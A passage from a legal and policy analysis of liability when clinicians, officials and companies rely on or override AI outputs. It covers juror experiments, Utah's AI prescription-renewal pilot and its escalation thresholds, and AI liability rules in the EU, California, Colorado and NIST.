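The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the gap between deleting and keeping the result amounts to about two readings out of 40. Most of the increase occurred even when the radiologists expected the result to be deleted, so automation bias probably mattered more than fear of a lawsuit. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, and real fear might have a larger effect. Deleting the AI's results would be a bad remedy anyway, because an injured patient would lose the evidence that the AI had flagged the case.

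Doctors' beliefs about the law matter here as much as the law itself. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, cite research showing that doctors change how they practise to avoid lawsuits but judge the actual risk poorly. The ten doctors they interviewed about an imaginary dosing tool said their own clinical judgment was still the best protection for patients and themselves. They also worried that they or their colleagues would default to the machine in a busy hospital. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected to be blamed for trusting the machine if a patient died. The jury experiments suggest the opposite, and a doctor who expects such blame may ignore a good tool.

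Raising the penalties would not necessarily make doctors rely less on AI. Using an economic model, *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds that doctors may use AI too little when their liability is moderate and too much when it is high. High liability gives the developer more reason to invest in accuracy, and doctors then rely on the more accurate product more than they should.

### Whether the figures could condemn a doctor who followed the AI

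If a 50% false discovery rate excuses a radiologist for rejecting a flag, a patient's lawyer could use the same rate against a doctor who accepted one. If a surgeon operated on a healthy person because of a false alarm, the lawyer would say that the surgeon knew half these alarms were wrong and went ahead without checking.

Whether that argument should succeed depends on what the doctor did about the flag. If p is the chance that the flag is right, acting on it makes sense when

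p × (benefit if it is right) > (1 − p) × (harm if it is wrong).

At a false discovery rate of 50%, p is one half, so following the flag is justified if the benefit exceeds the harm. A second scan for a suspected brain bleed easily meets that test. An operation based on the flag alone usually would not, because the surgeon could have confirmed the finding first. So at the same error rate, one doctor can be justified in following the AI and another can be at fault for it. The rate can also consistently be used to defend a third doctor who rejected the flag after a careful look.

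None of these experiments tests how jurors would react. Tobia's and Tacconelli's participants mostly found doctors who had followed harmful advice reasonable, but they saw no error rates. Bernstein's participants saw an error rate of only 1% when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, and it helped the radiologist. A rate of 20% might hurt instead. But Bernstein's team suggests that reminding people that AI is imperfect may make them more tolerant of human error in general, in which case a high error rate could help even a doctor who followed the tool. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing an unnecessary operation after a false alarm and varying the false discovery rate.

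Jurors might also want to blame someone other than the doctor. A late-2026 brief from the American Medical Association gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Dividing responsibility makes sense, since a hospital that sets a tool to flag almost anything has chosen the false alarms its radiologists must deal with. But in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with 199 mock jurors that was not specifically about medicine, a third of the jurors put some blame on the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, that blame often moved to the victim and to the person using the system, who in a hospital would be the doctor.

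### From written scenarios to real verdicts

Participants in these studies read a short text and answered alone, whereas jurors in a real trial spend days hearing experts from both sides, seeing the scan, watching the radiologist answer questions, and arguing with each other before they decide. In the dosing experiments, the researchers also told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove. An expert at trial could explain the AI's error rate far better than one sentence does, or confuse jurors with competing statistics.

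Group decisions could also magnify the effect. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like Bernstein's participants. If 72.9% of that population would side with the patient, there is about a 92% chance that at least seven of the 12 start out on the patient's side. If 48.8% would, the chance is about 36%. Discussion often moves a jury towards its starting majority, so a 24-point gap in individual judgments could become a larger gap in verdicts. But lawyers help choose jurors and argue the case, so the real figures would differ.

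No real verdict on a doctor's disagreement with an AI has come to light. Tacconelli and colleagues write that there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and Penn State points out that most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years. The experiments may influence outcomes before a verdict appears. The law professor Brian Sheppard, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says hospitals can use such results to decide whether to settle. A hospital that expects three in four jurors to side against its radiologist will offer more than one that expects half to.

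## Automatic prescription renewal in Utah

In a Utah pilot, software decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. If the pilot goes as planned, most renewals will eventually reach the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with an AI has at least looked at the scan. At that stage, the escalation threshold will determine whether a human is involved at all.

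Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its renewal pilot started in January 2026 and covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by the health law professor Michelle Mello. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

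### When a request goes to a doctor

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. A request goes through four steps.

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
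2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI system must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information, suggests a complication from the drug, or is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement gives no number for those thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Apart from these escalations, doctors check less as the pilot goes on.

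| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. If each patient makes one request, that would mean 100 checks instead of 1,000.

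### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a wrong renewal costs 1,000 units, counting harm to the patient, and a doctor's review costs 20. If p is the chance that a renewal is wrong, the Learned Hand formula calls for a review when

1,000 × p > 20, or p > 2%.

This assumes the doctor catches every error. A doctor who catches 70% of them saves only 700 × p, which raises the threshold to about 2.9%. Review can also delay treatment. If the delay does patients another 30 units of harm on average, because some run out of pills, the threshold for a perfect reviewer is 5%. Someone has to choose these figures, and the software's confidence doesn't help them do it.

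The calculation also fails if the system's stated chance of error is wrong. The table shows three groups of 1,000 requests, with the threshold at 2%.

| Reported chance of error | True chance | Loss without review | Cost of reviewing all | What the system does | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | Renews | Renew |
| 1% | 5% | 50,000 | 20,000 | Renews | Send to a doctor |
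| 5% | 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | Sends to a doctor | Renew |

In the second group, 50 patients get a wrong renewal, although the system's figures implied only ten would. No doctor saw these cases, so none overrode a warning. The doctors are in the same position as the driver of a car that never issues its handover demand. Responsibility falls on whoever chose the threshold and whoever should have checked that renewals with a reported 1% chance of error were wrong about 1% of the time.

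These people have made part of each decision in advance. If they raise the threshold from 2% to 4%, the system renews every prescription in between without anyone looking at the patient. If the system always understates its errors fivefold, they can correct for this by lowering the threshold to a reported 0.4%, but first someone has to discover the error by having doctors check a sample of the cases the software was sure about. The sampling in phase three could do this, but the agreement's benchmarks measure things like approvals, agreement with doctors and patient satisfaction, not calibration.

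Another protection is a rule that ignores the software's confidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed that Doctronic ask patients on three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding about things such as unusual bruising, recent aspirin use and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor, however confident the system was. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

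### The first five months

The state published early results in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

- Of 720 recommended renewals, the reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on the other 65.
- A second doctor looked at those 65 and thought about 43 of them were fine as they stood, leaving about 22 that neither doctor would approve without more information.
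- Of 280 escalated cases, doctors thought about 193 belonged with a doctor and 87 did not.

The figures are encouraging but are weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent review. The second doctor saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the software didn't find out, the doctor could easily miss it too. The American College of Physicians has objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

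About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even 250 renewals without a serious incident would be consistent with a true incident rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A rate that high would harm many people if the programme grew to tens of thousands of patients.

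Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after seeing which escalations were overcautious. But a good threshold produces many escalations that look unnecessary afterwards. If the threshold is a 2% chance that renewal is unsafe, about 98% of cases just over it would have been safe to renew. So the 87 unnecessary escalations are not in themselves a reason to relax the threshold. The state seems to accept this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

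The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. By October, Utah's programme also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### What the state waived, and who pays

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when it renews prescriptions under the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor for relying on the software as the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

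The state's agreement with Doctronic preserves injured patients' legal remedies and requires the company to cover claims against the two state offices involved. Doctronic's terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Undated slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements but do not give the new wording.

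A cap on damages also affects the threshold a company would want to set. Suppose the company pays only a fifth of each loss, because of the cap and because some patients never sue. A wrong renewal then costs it 200 units instead of 1,000, so a 20-unit review saves it money only when the chance of error is above 10%, while patients would want a doctor to see the case at 2%.

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Insurance may make money available, but a patient still has to show that someone is liable. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. The named doctor could become a moral crumple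 zone, taking the blame for the software's decision because no other licensed person is attached to it.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused, mainly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good reason to refuse during phase one, but not during phase three.

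### What prescribers want

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 Americans who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Few wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is roughly what Utah is testing. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk refills.

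The survey then asked how much a calibrated escalation threshold would affect respondents' willingness to let AI prescribe, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without one. The question offered no option for people who opposed AI prescribing even with a threshold, and many of them probably chose this answer too.

Respondents also compared the safety of two AI agents with that of an agent that never escalates. On a five-point scale where 3 means "about the same", they gave the agent with calibrated escalation 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. So they thought a badly calibrated safeguard was worse than none, which can be true if the safeguard leads people to stop checking. But some respondents may just have reacted to the word "uncalibrated".

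Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to be mainly responsible for setting the threshold. A combined 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or some other oversight body, though no single option won a majority. In Utah, Doctronic proposed the escalation rules and the state approved them.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that safeguards like these would make an autonomous system more like a supervised tool. That depends on how often the system escalates cases to a doctor. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so even with careful escalation, most patients might have no doctor involved before their prescription is renewed.

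### Who prescribers would blame

The survey also asked about four versions of a case in which an AI agent issues a new prescription and the patient has a serious reaction.

| Version | AI's confidence | What the clinician knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Not told the confidence, not asked to review |
| 2 | High | Not told the confidence, not asked to review |
| 3 | Low | Told the confidence, reviewed the case, agreed and recorded why |
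| 4 | High | Told the confidence, reviewed the case, agreed and recorded why |

Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. On average, they blamed the three organisations more than the two individuals in every version. The difference was least certain in version 3, where the clinician had approved a decision the AI was uncertain about. The average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom respondents blamed least in every version, so it understates how much they blamed the clinician.

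The system's confidence made little difference to the ratings. Without a review, the AI company's rating was 0.29 points higher when the system was confident than when it was unsure. With a review, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points lower when the system was confident. These differences are about 6% and 3% of the scale, and they come from exploratory comparisons that the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

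The first shift is a little surprising. In version 1 the system recorded uncertainty but proceeded without alerting anyone, and a court might well find that harder to excuse than a mistake made with high confidence. Respondents seem to have cared more about the overconfidence. The researchers read the second shift as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly decide under uncertainty. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.16 points is weak support, and the researchers never directly asked clinicians whether they would accept liability.

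Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues recruited them through email lists, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The researchers expect some bias against AI. Prescribers also have an interest in blaming organisations, and one respondent said, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." Jurors might divide the blame differently.

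### Missing knowledge and real ambiguity

A system can be unsure because it has seen too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty) or because several treatments are reasonable and the evidence doesn't favour one (aleatoric uncertainty). More training data should reduce the first kind but not the second.

LaRocco and colleagues described both situations without using these terms. About 60% of respondents said the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, while 22.7% would treat them the same. When the evidence was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options with the AI's confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When the system lacked experience of similar patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted only the clinical data. Withholding the AI's recommendation in such cases is a sensible guard against automation bias.

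The paper proposes dividing liability along the same line. If the system lacked knowledge, responsibility would fall mainly on the developer, which failed to recognise the limits of its product. If the case was truly ambiguous, responsibility would fall mainly on the clinician who made the final choice. This makes each party responsible for something it can influence. But a clinician who chooses between two reasonable treatments has usually not been negligent, so in ambiguous cases the patient may receive no compensation.

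It would also be hard to apply to one patient. The paper cites several techniques for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but its appendix acknowledges the objection that the distinction may be unstable in practice because patients often present both at once. The researchers reply that the separation need not be perfect, as long as each decision leaves some signal that others can audit. That is a good reason to record the signal, but a much weaker basis for deciding who pays. A developer whose software labels the uncertainty would also benefit from calling it ambiguity.

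Some doubt fits neither category well. A kidney test may be in a hospital's records but not in Surescripts, which shows only what pharmacies dispensed. More training data would not reveal the result, and the case would not be ambiguous to anyone who had seen the result. In its memo, the state recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit, but let them refuse, partly because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor. The state also argues that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the state calls kidney results relevant in the same memo. If a patient is harmed because nobody saw such a result, the state's decision to make record-sharing optional is part of the cause.

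### Averages and individual decisions

LaRocco and colleagues distinguish documentation transparency, which means publishing a system's overall performance, from inferential transparency, which means showing the basis for each decision when the system makes it. They argue that American regulation concentrates on the first. Utah's 91% agreement rate is an example, since an injured patient can't learn from it whether the software was uncertain about their renewal.

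Under the agreement, Doctronic will log "every decision point" and make the log available for review, but the agreement does not specify who may see it. It also exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to give patients their medical records. A patient who wanted to know why no doctor saw their request would need the reported confidence, the threshold in force that day and any conflicting information.

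Individual records are not enough either. A log entry showing a 1% chance of error looks reassuring even if the true chance was 5%, and an investigator can find that out only by checking how often other renewals with the same score went wrong.

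## Statutes in the European Union and the United States

Utah set out Doctronic's duties in an agreement with that one company, but a statute has to work for thousands of systems its drafters have never seen. Some of these attach a probability to every answer, while others give no sign of doubt. The broadest attempt so far is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job, and many tools for police and courts. The Act excludes military systems, and cars mostly follow separate vehicle rules.

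### What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Output that deployers can interpret, and instructions that describe the system's limits |
| 14 | Developer | A design that lets people oversee the system and reject its output |
| 15 | Developer | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions |
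| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, with competent people overseeing it |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for a person whom a decision has harmed |

Article 15 requires the instructions to give "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". Article 13 requires them to also describe any foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. If the developer of face recognition software knew that shadowed images produced more false matches, it would have to tell the police force that bought the product, but these articles would not require the police to tell a judge.

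Article 14 names automation bias and says the people who oversee a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The trial of doctors trained in AI in Pakistan and the experiment with Wisconsin's cautions both suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to test whether the overseers catch errors, which is what Ben Green wanted from governments.

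The same article has a firmer rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, which bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Dillon's case, a rule like this would have required two people to compare the photographs before anyone acted on the match. But EU countries can exempt the police and border authorities, the deployers most likely to detain the wrong person, where they consider the rule disproportionate.

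Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a benefits agency. It must follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the instructions tell staff to check every flag below 80% confidence and the agency lets them skip the check on busy days, the agency has broken the Act. The case against the agency is much weaker if the instructions don't mention low-confidence flags, so the deployer's duty depends a good deal on what the developer wrote.

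Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention confidence, but it would be hard to call an explanation meaningful if it left out that the system had reported a confidence barely above 50 percent.

A large company that breaches its duties under Articles 13 to 15 or Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies. Anyone can complain to the regulator, but the Act does not give the injured person a right to damages.

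### Whether each output needs a confidence score

None of these articles requires a confidence score for each output. The accuracy that a developer declares under Article 15 is an average, which can hide many doubtful cases. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 benefit claims as probably ineligible. It assigns high confidence to 9,000 of the flags, and 96% of those are right. It assigns 55% confidence to the other 1,000, and 55% of those are right. About 92% of all the flags are right, and the developer can truthfully declare that figure even though 1,000 people were flagged on little better than a guess.

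Article 13 arguably requires more in such a case. Staff can't interpret the flags properly if the weak ones look like the strong ones, and the software has already calculated the difference. A court might well accept this argument against a developer that calculates a score and hides it. The argument would be much weaker for a system that never calculates one, because Article 13 requires information for interpreting outputs only "where applicable".

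A bare duty to display a score could also backfire, because the Act does not mention calibration and a badly overconfident score may be worse than none. Technical standards could fill this gap by listing calibration error among the metrics to declare, and a developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. But the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

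### The postponed start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, biometrics and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

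Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original text, the duties applied to those systems only if their design changed significantly, but public authorities had to make theirs comply by August 2030 in any case. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. A deployer could answer that it covers only high-risk systems and that the rules defining those systems do not yet apply.

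Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the requirements without fixing this. The missing standards were a fair reason for delay, since developers would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. But the delay disadvantages people who are refused a job or a benefit before December 2027, because the systems used in their cases do not have to be designed to comply with Article 14.

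### When a credit score is itself the decision

The postponement does not affect the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. For a long time, lenders could reply that a bank employee had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected an argument by SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

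The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court also saw a gap in protection if SCHUFA was right that only the lender made the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know the method.

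Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person needs safeguards, which normally include a human who can review the case. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court added that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

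The judges did not say what percentage counts as "draws strongly". If officers refuse 990 of every 1,000 flagged claims, the flag is clearly determining most of the decisions. If they refuse 700 and can explain the other 300, it probably isn't. The refusal rate is a better test than what decision-makers say influenced them, as in *Loomis*, because it measures what they did. It is worse at identifying a useful tool, because officers can refuse 990 claims either when the score is very accurate or when they follow it blindly.

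### Software as a product

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software by itself was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. Makers remain responsible for defects that their own updates introduce, so a developer whose update ruined a medical tool's calibration could not argue in defence that the tool was sound when the hospital bought it.

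The injured person must normally prove a defect, a harm and a link between them. That is difficult if the evidence is on the maker's servers. A claimant who presents a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
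- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The first presumption would have mattered in *Benavides*, where Judge Bloom did not treat the missing crash data as proof of a defect. As worded, the directive applies this presumption whether or not the failure to disclose was deliberate. The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act. Once the high-risk duties apply, a patient could argue that a diagnostic tool breached Article 13 by concealing the uncertainty of its output, so the court should presume a defect.

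The directive also treats shared blame differently from Florida law, under which Tesla owes only its 33% share of the compensation in *Benavides*. Under the directive, a maker owes the victim the full amount even if a third person, such as a driver or a doctor, helped to cause the harm, and must then try to recover a share from that person. A developer could still argue that a displayed warning made its product safe enough. If that argument fails, the developer can't reduce the victim's compensation by blaming the doctor who ignored the warning.

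But the directive covers only these harms to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of personal data files. Losing a loan or benefit does not count by itself, and neither does discrimination. A night in jail after a false face match would count only if it led to one of the listed harms.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

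The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

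Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already placed heavy burdens on companies, and that national courts could adapt their ordinary negligence rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave legal uncertainty. Critics also pointed out that victims would face 27 national systems, and that the Product Liability Directive does not help people whose only loss is financial or whose complaint is against a deployer.

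The critics are right about the gap, but the proposal would have filled less of it than they suggest. Its preamble excluded harm from human decisions in which the AI had only given information or advice, because the drafters thought a claimant could trace such harm to the human as easily as in a case without AI. The exclusion would have covered the detective with a 93% match, the doctor with ChatGPT's diagnosis and the judge with a risk score. The drafters' reasoning is doubtful, because tracing the harm to a doctor doesn't establish whether the doctor was at fault or whether someone else hid the AI's uncertainty.

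### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much shorter. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Such a defence amounts to blaming the computer, which Helen Nissenbaum identified as one of four barriers to accountability.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. A developer that may not blame the model can therefore still argue that the doctor saw the warning and ignored it. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so a plaintiff still needs a ground for suing, such as negligence. Few defendants in the cases so far have relied on the forbidden defence. Tesla blamed McGee, and the Florida police agencies mostly blamed each other.

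Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply to larger businesses, and only where software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. An employee who approves whatever the screen recommends would not count. A company that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has a reason to show its staff the confidence score and teach them what it means.

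### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American AI statute in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the new law drops the old one's requirements for reasonable care, a risk management programme and impact assessments, and relies mostly on disclosure.

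Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about work, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Most of the law exempts hospitals covered by federal health privacy law and medical devices the Food and Drug Administration oversees, so it would seldom apply to the radiologists' cases.

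Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and when not to use it. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the technology played. The person affected can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, know the output's "material limitations", and not "default to the system output". These conditions describe well what an overseer needs, but the employee who made the original decision doesn't have to meet any of them.

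The statute doesn't mention confidence scores, but the rules that accompany it may. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a deployer to disclose a person's score if it was a principal reason for the outcome. One of its examples is a tenant who must pay a larger deposit because of a property damage score of 82 out of 100. The tenant would learn the score but not how often people with that score damage property, which is also the problem with a "93% match". A more useful provision would require a deployer that refused someone because of missing information to say so and to specify what else it needed.

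A revised draft followed in October. Under this draft, officials would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software.

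That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which only the deployer is likely to have. The statute also expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point. It is harder to decide which decisions are consistent with a doubtful output. If a system flags a case with 55% confidence, a refusal is consistent with the flag but hardly with such low confidence.

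Crenshaw also opposes a rule requiring deployers to disclose a person's final score on request, because people could use scores to learn how a fraud model works. The risk from a single score seems small, though thousands of them might reveal a good deal. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January as the office's deadline for adopting rules.

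Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the law's many exemptions and the fact that individuals cannot sue under it. People can still sue under older laws, and the new statute provides that using automated technology is no defence to any other legal obligation. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. A developer is not liable in these cases if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer had not intended, documented or marketed.

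Colorado also treats human review differently from California. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a decision can still fall under Colorado's law when a person has reviewed the output. To show that the law does not apply, a company would have to argue that the reviewer's judgment was independent enough that the output did not influence the result.

### The voluntary NIST framework

The United States has no general federal statute like the AI Act. The closest national text on uncertainty is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output, and to include measures of uncertainty with performance tests. Those measures show how far to trust a test result, such as 92% accuracy give or take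 two points, not how sure the system is about one person.

An earlier NIST paper, published in 2021 on explainable AI, went further. One of its four principles is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has reached sufficient confidence in its output. In effect, the system should otherwise abstain. NIST let each organisation decide how much confidence is sufficient.

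Ignoring either document is not illegal, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use them as evidence of what a careful deployer does, and a jury might be impressed that a federal agency had described the precaution years earlier. Colorado's 2024 law would have given the framework more force by offering a defence to companies that followed it and corrected their own violations, but the replacement law does not mention NIST.

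### A benefits claim refused at 55%

Suppose a company sells the tool with the 92% average to a public agency. In 2028 the tool flags a woman's claim for rent support as probably ineligible because of undeclared earnings, with 55% confidence. The officer refuses the claim that afternoon. The earnings belonged to someone with a similar name. An appeal reverses the refusal some months later, but by then she has had to move, at a cost of $3,000.

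Checking the claim with her employer and bank would have cost the agency $300 in staff time. At 55% confidence, the flag had a 45% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from skipping the check was $1,350. An officer who saw the confidence figure and skipped the check was therefore careless under the Learned Hand formula. If the figure had been hidden, an officer with only the published average would have put the chance of error at 8% and the expected loss at $240. Skipping the check would then have looked reasonable, because the expected loss was less than the cost of checking.

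| Rule | If the screen showed 55% | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The agency, if it ignored the instructions or gave oversight to untrained staff | The agency, if it switched the figure off; perhaps the developer, if it never displayed it |
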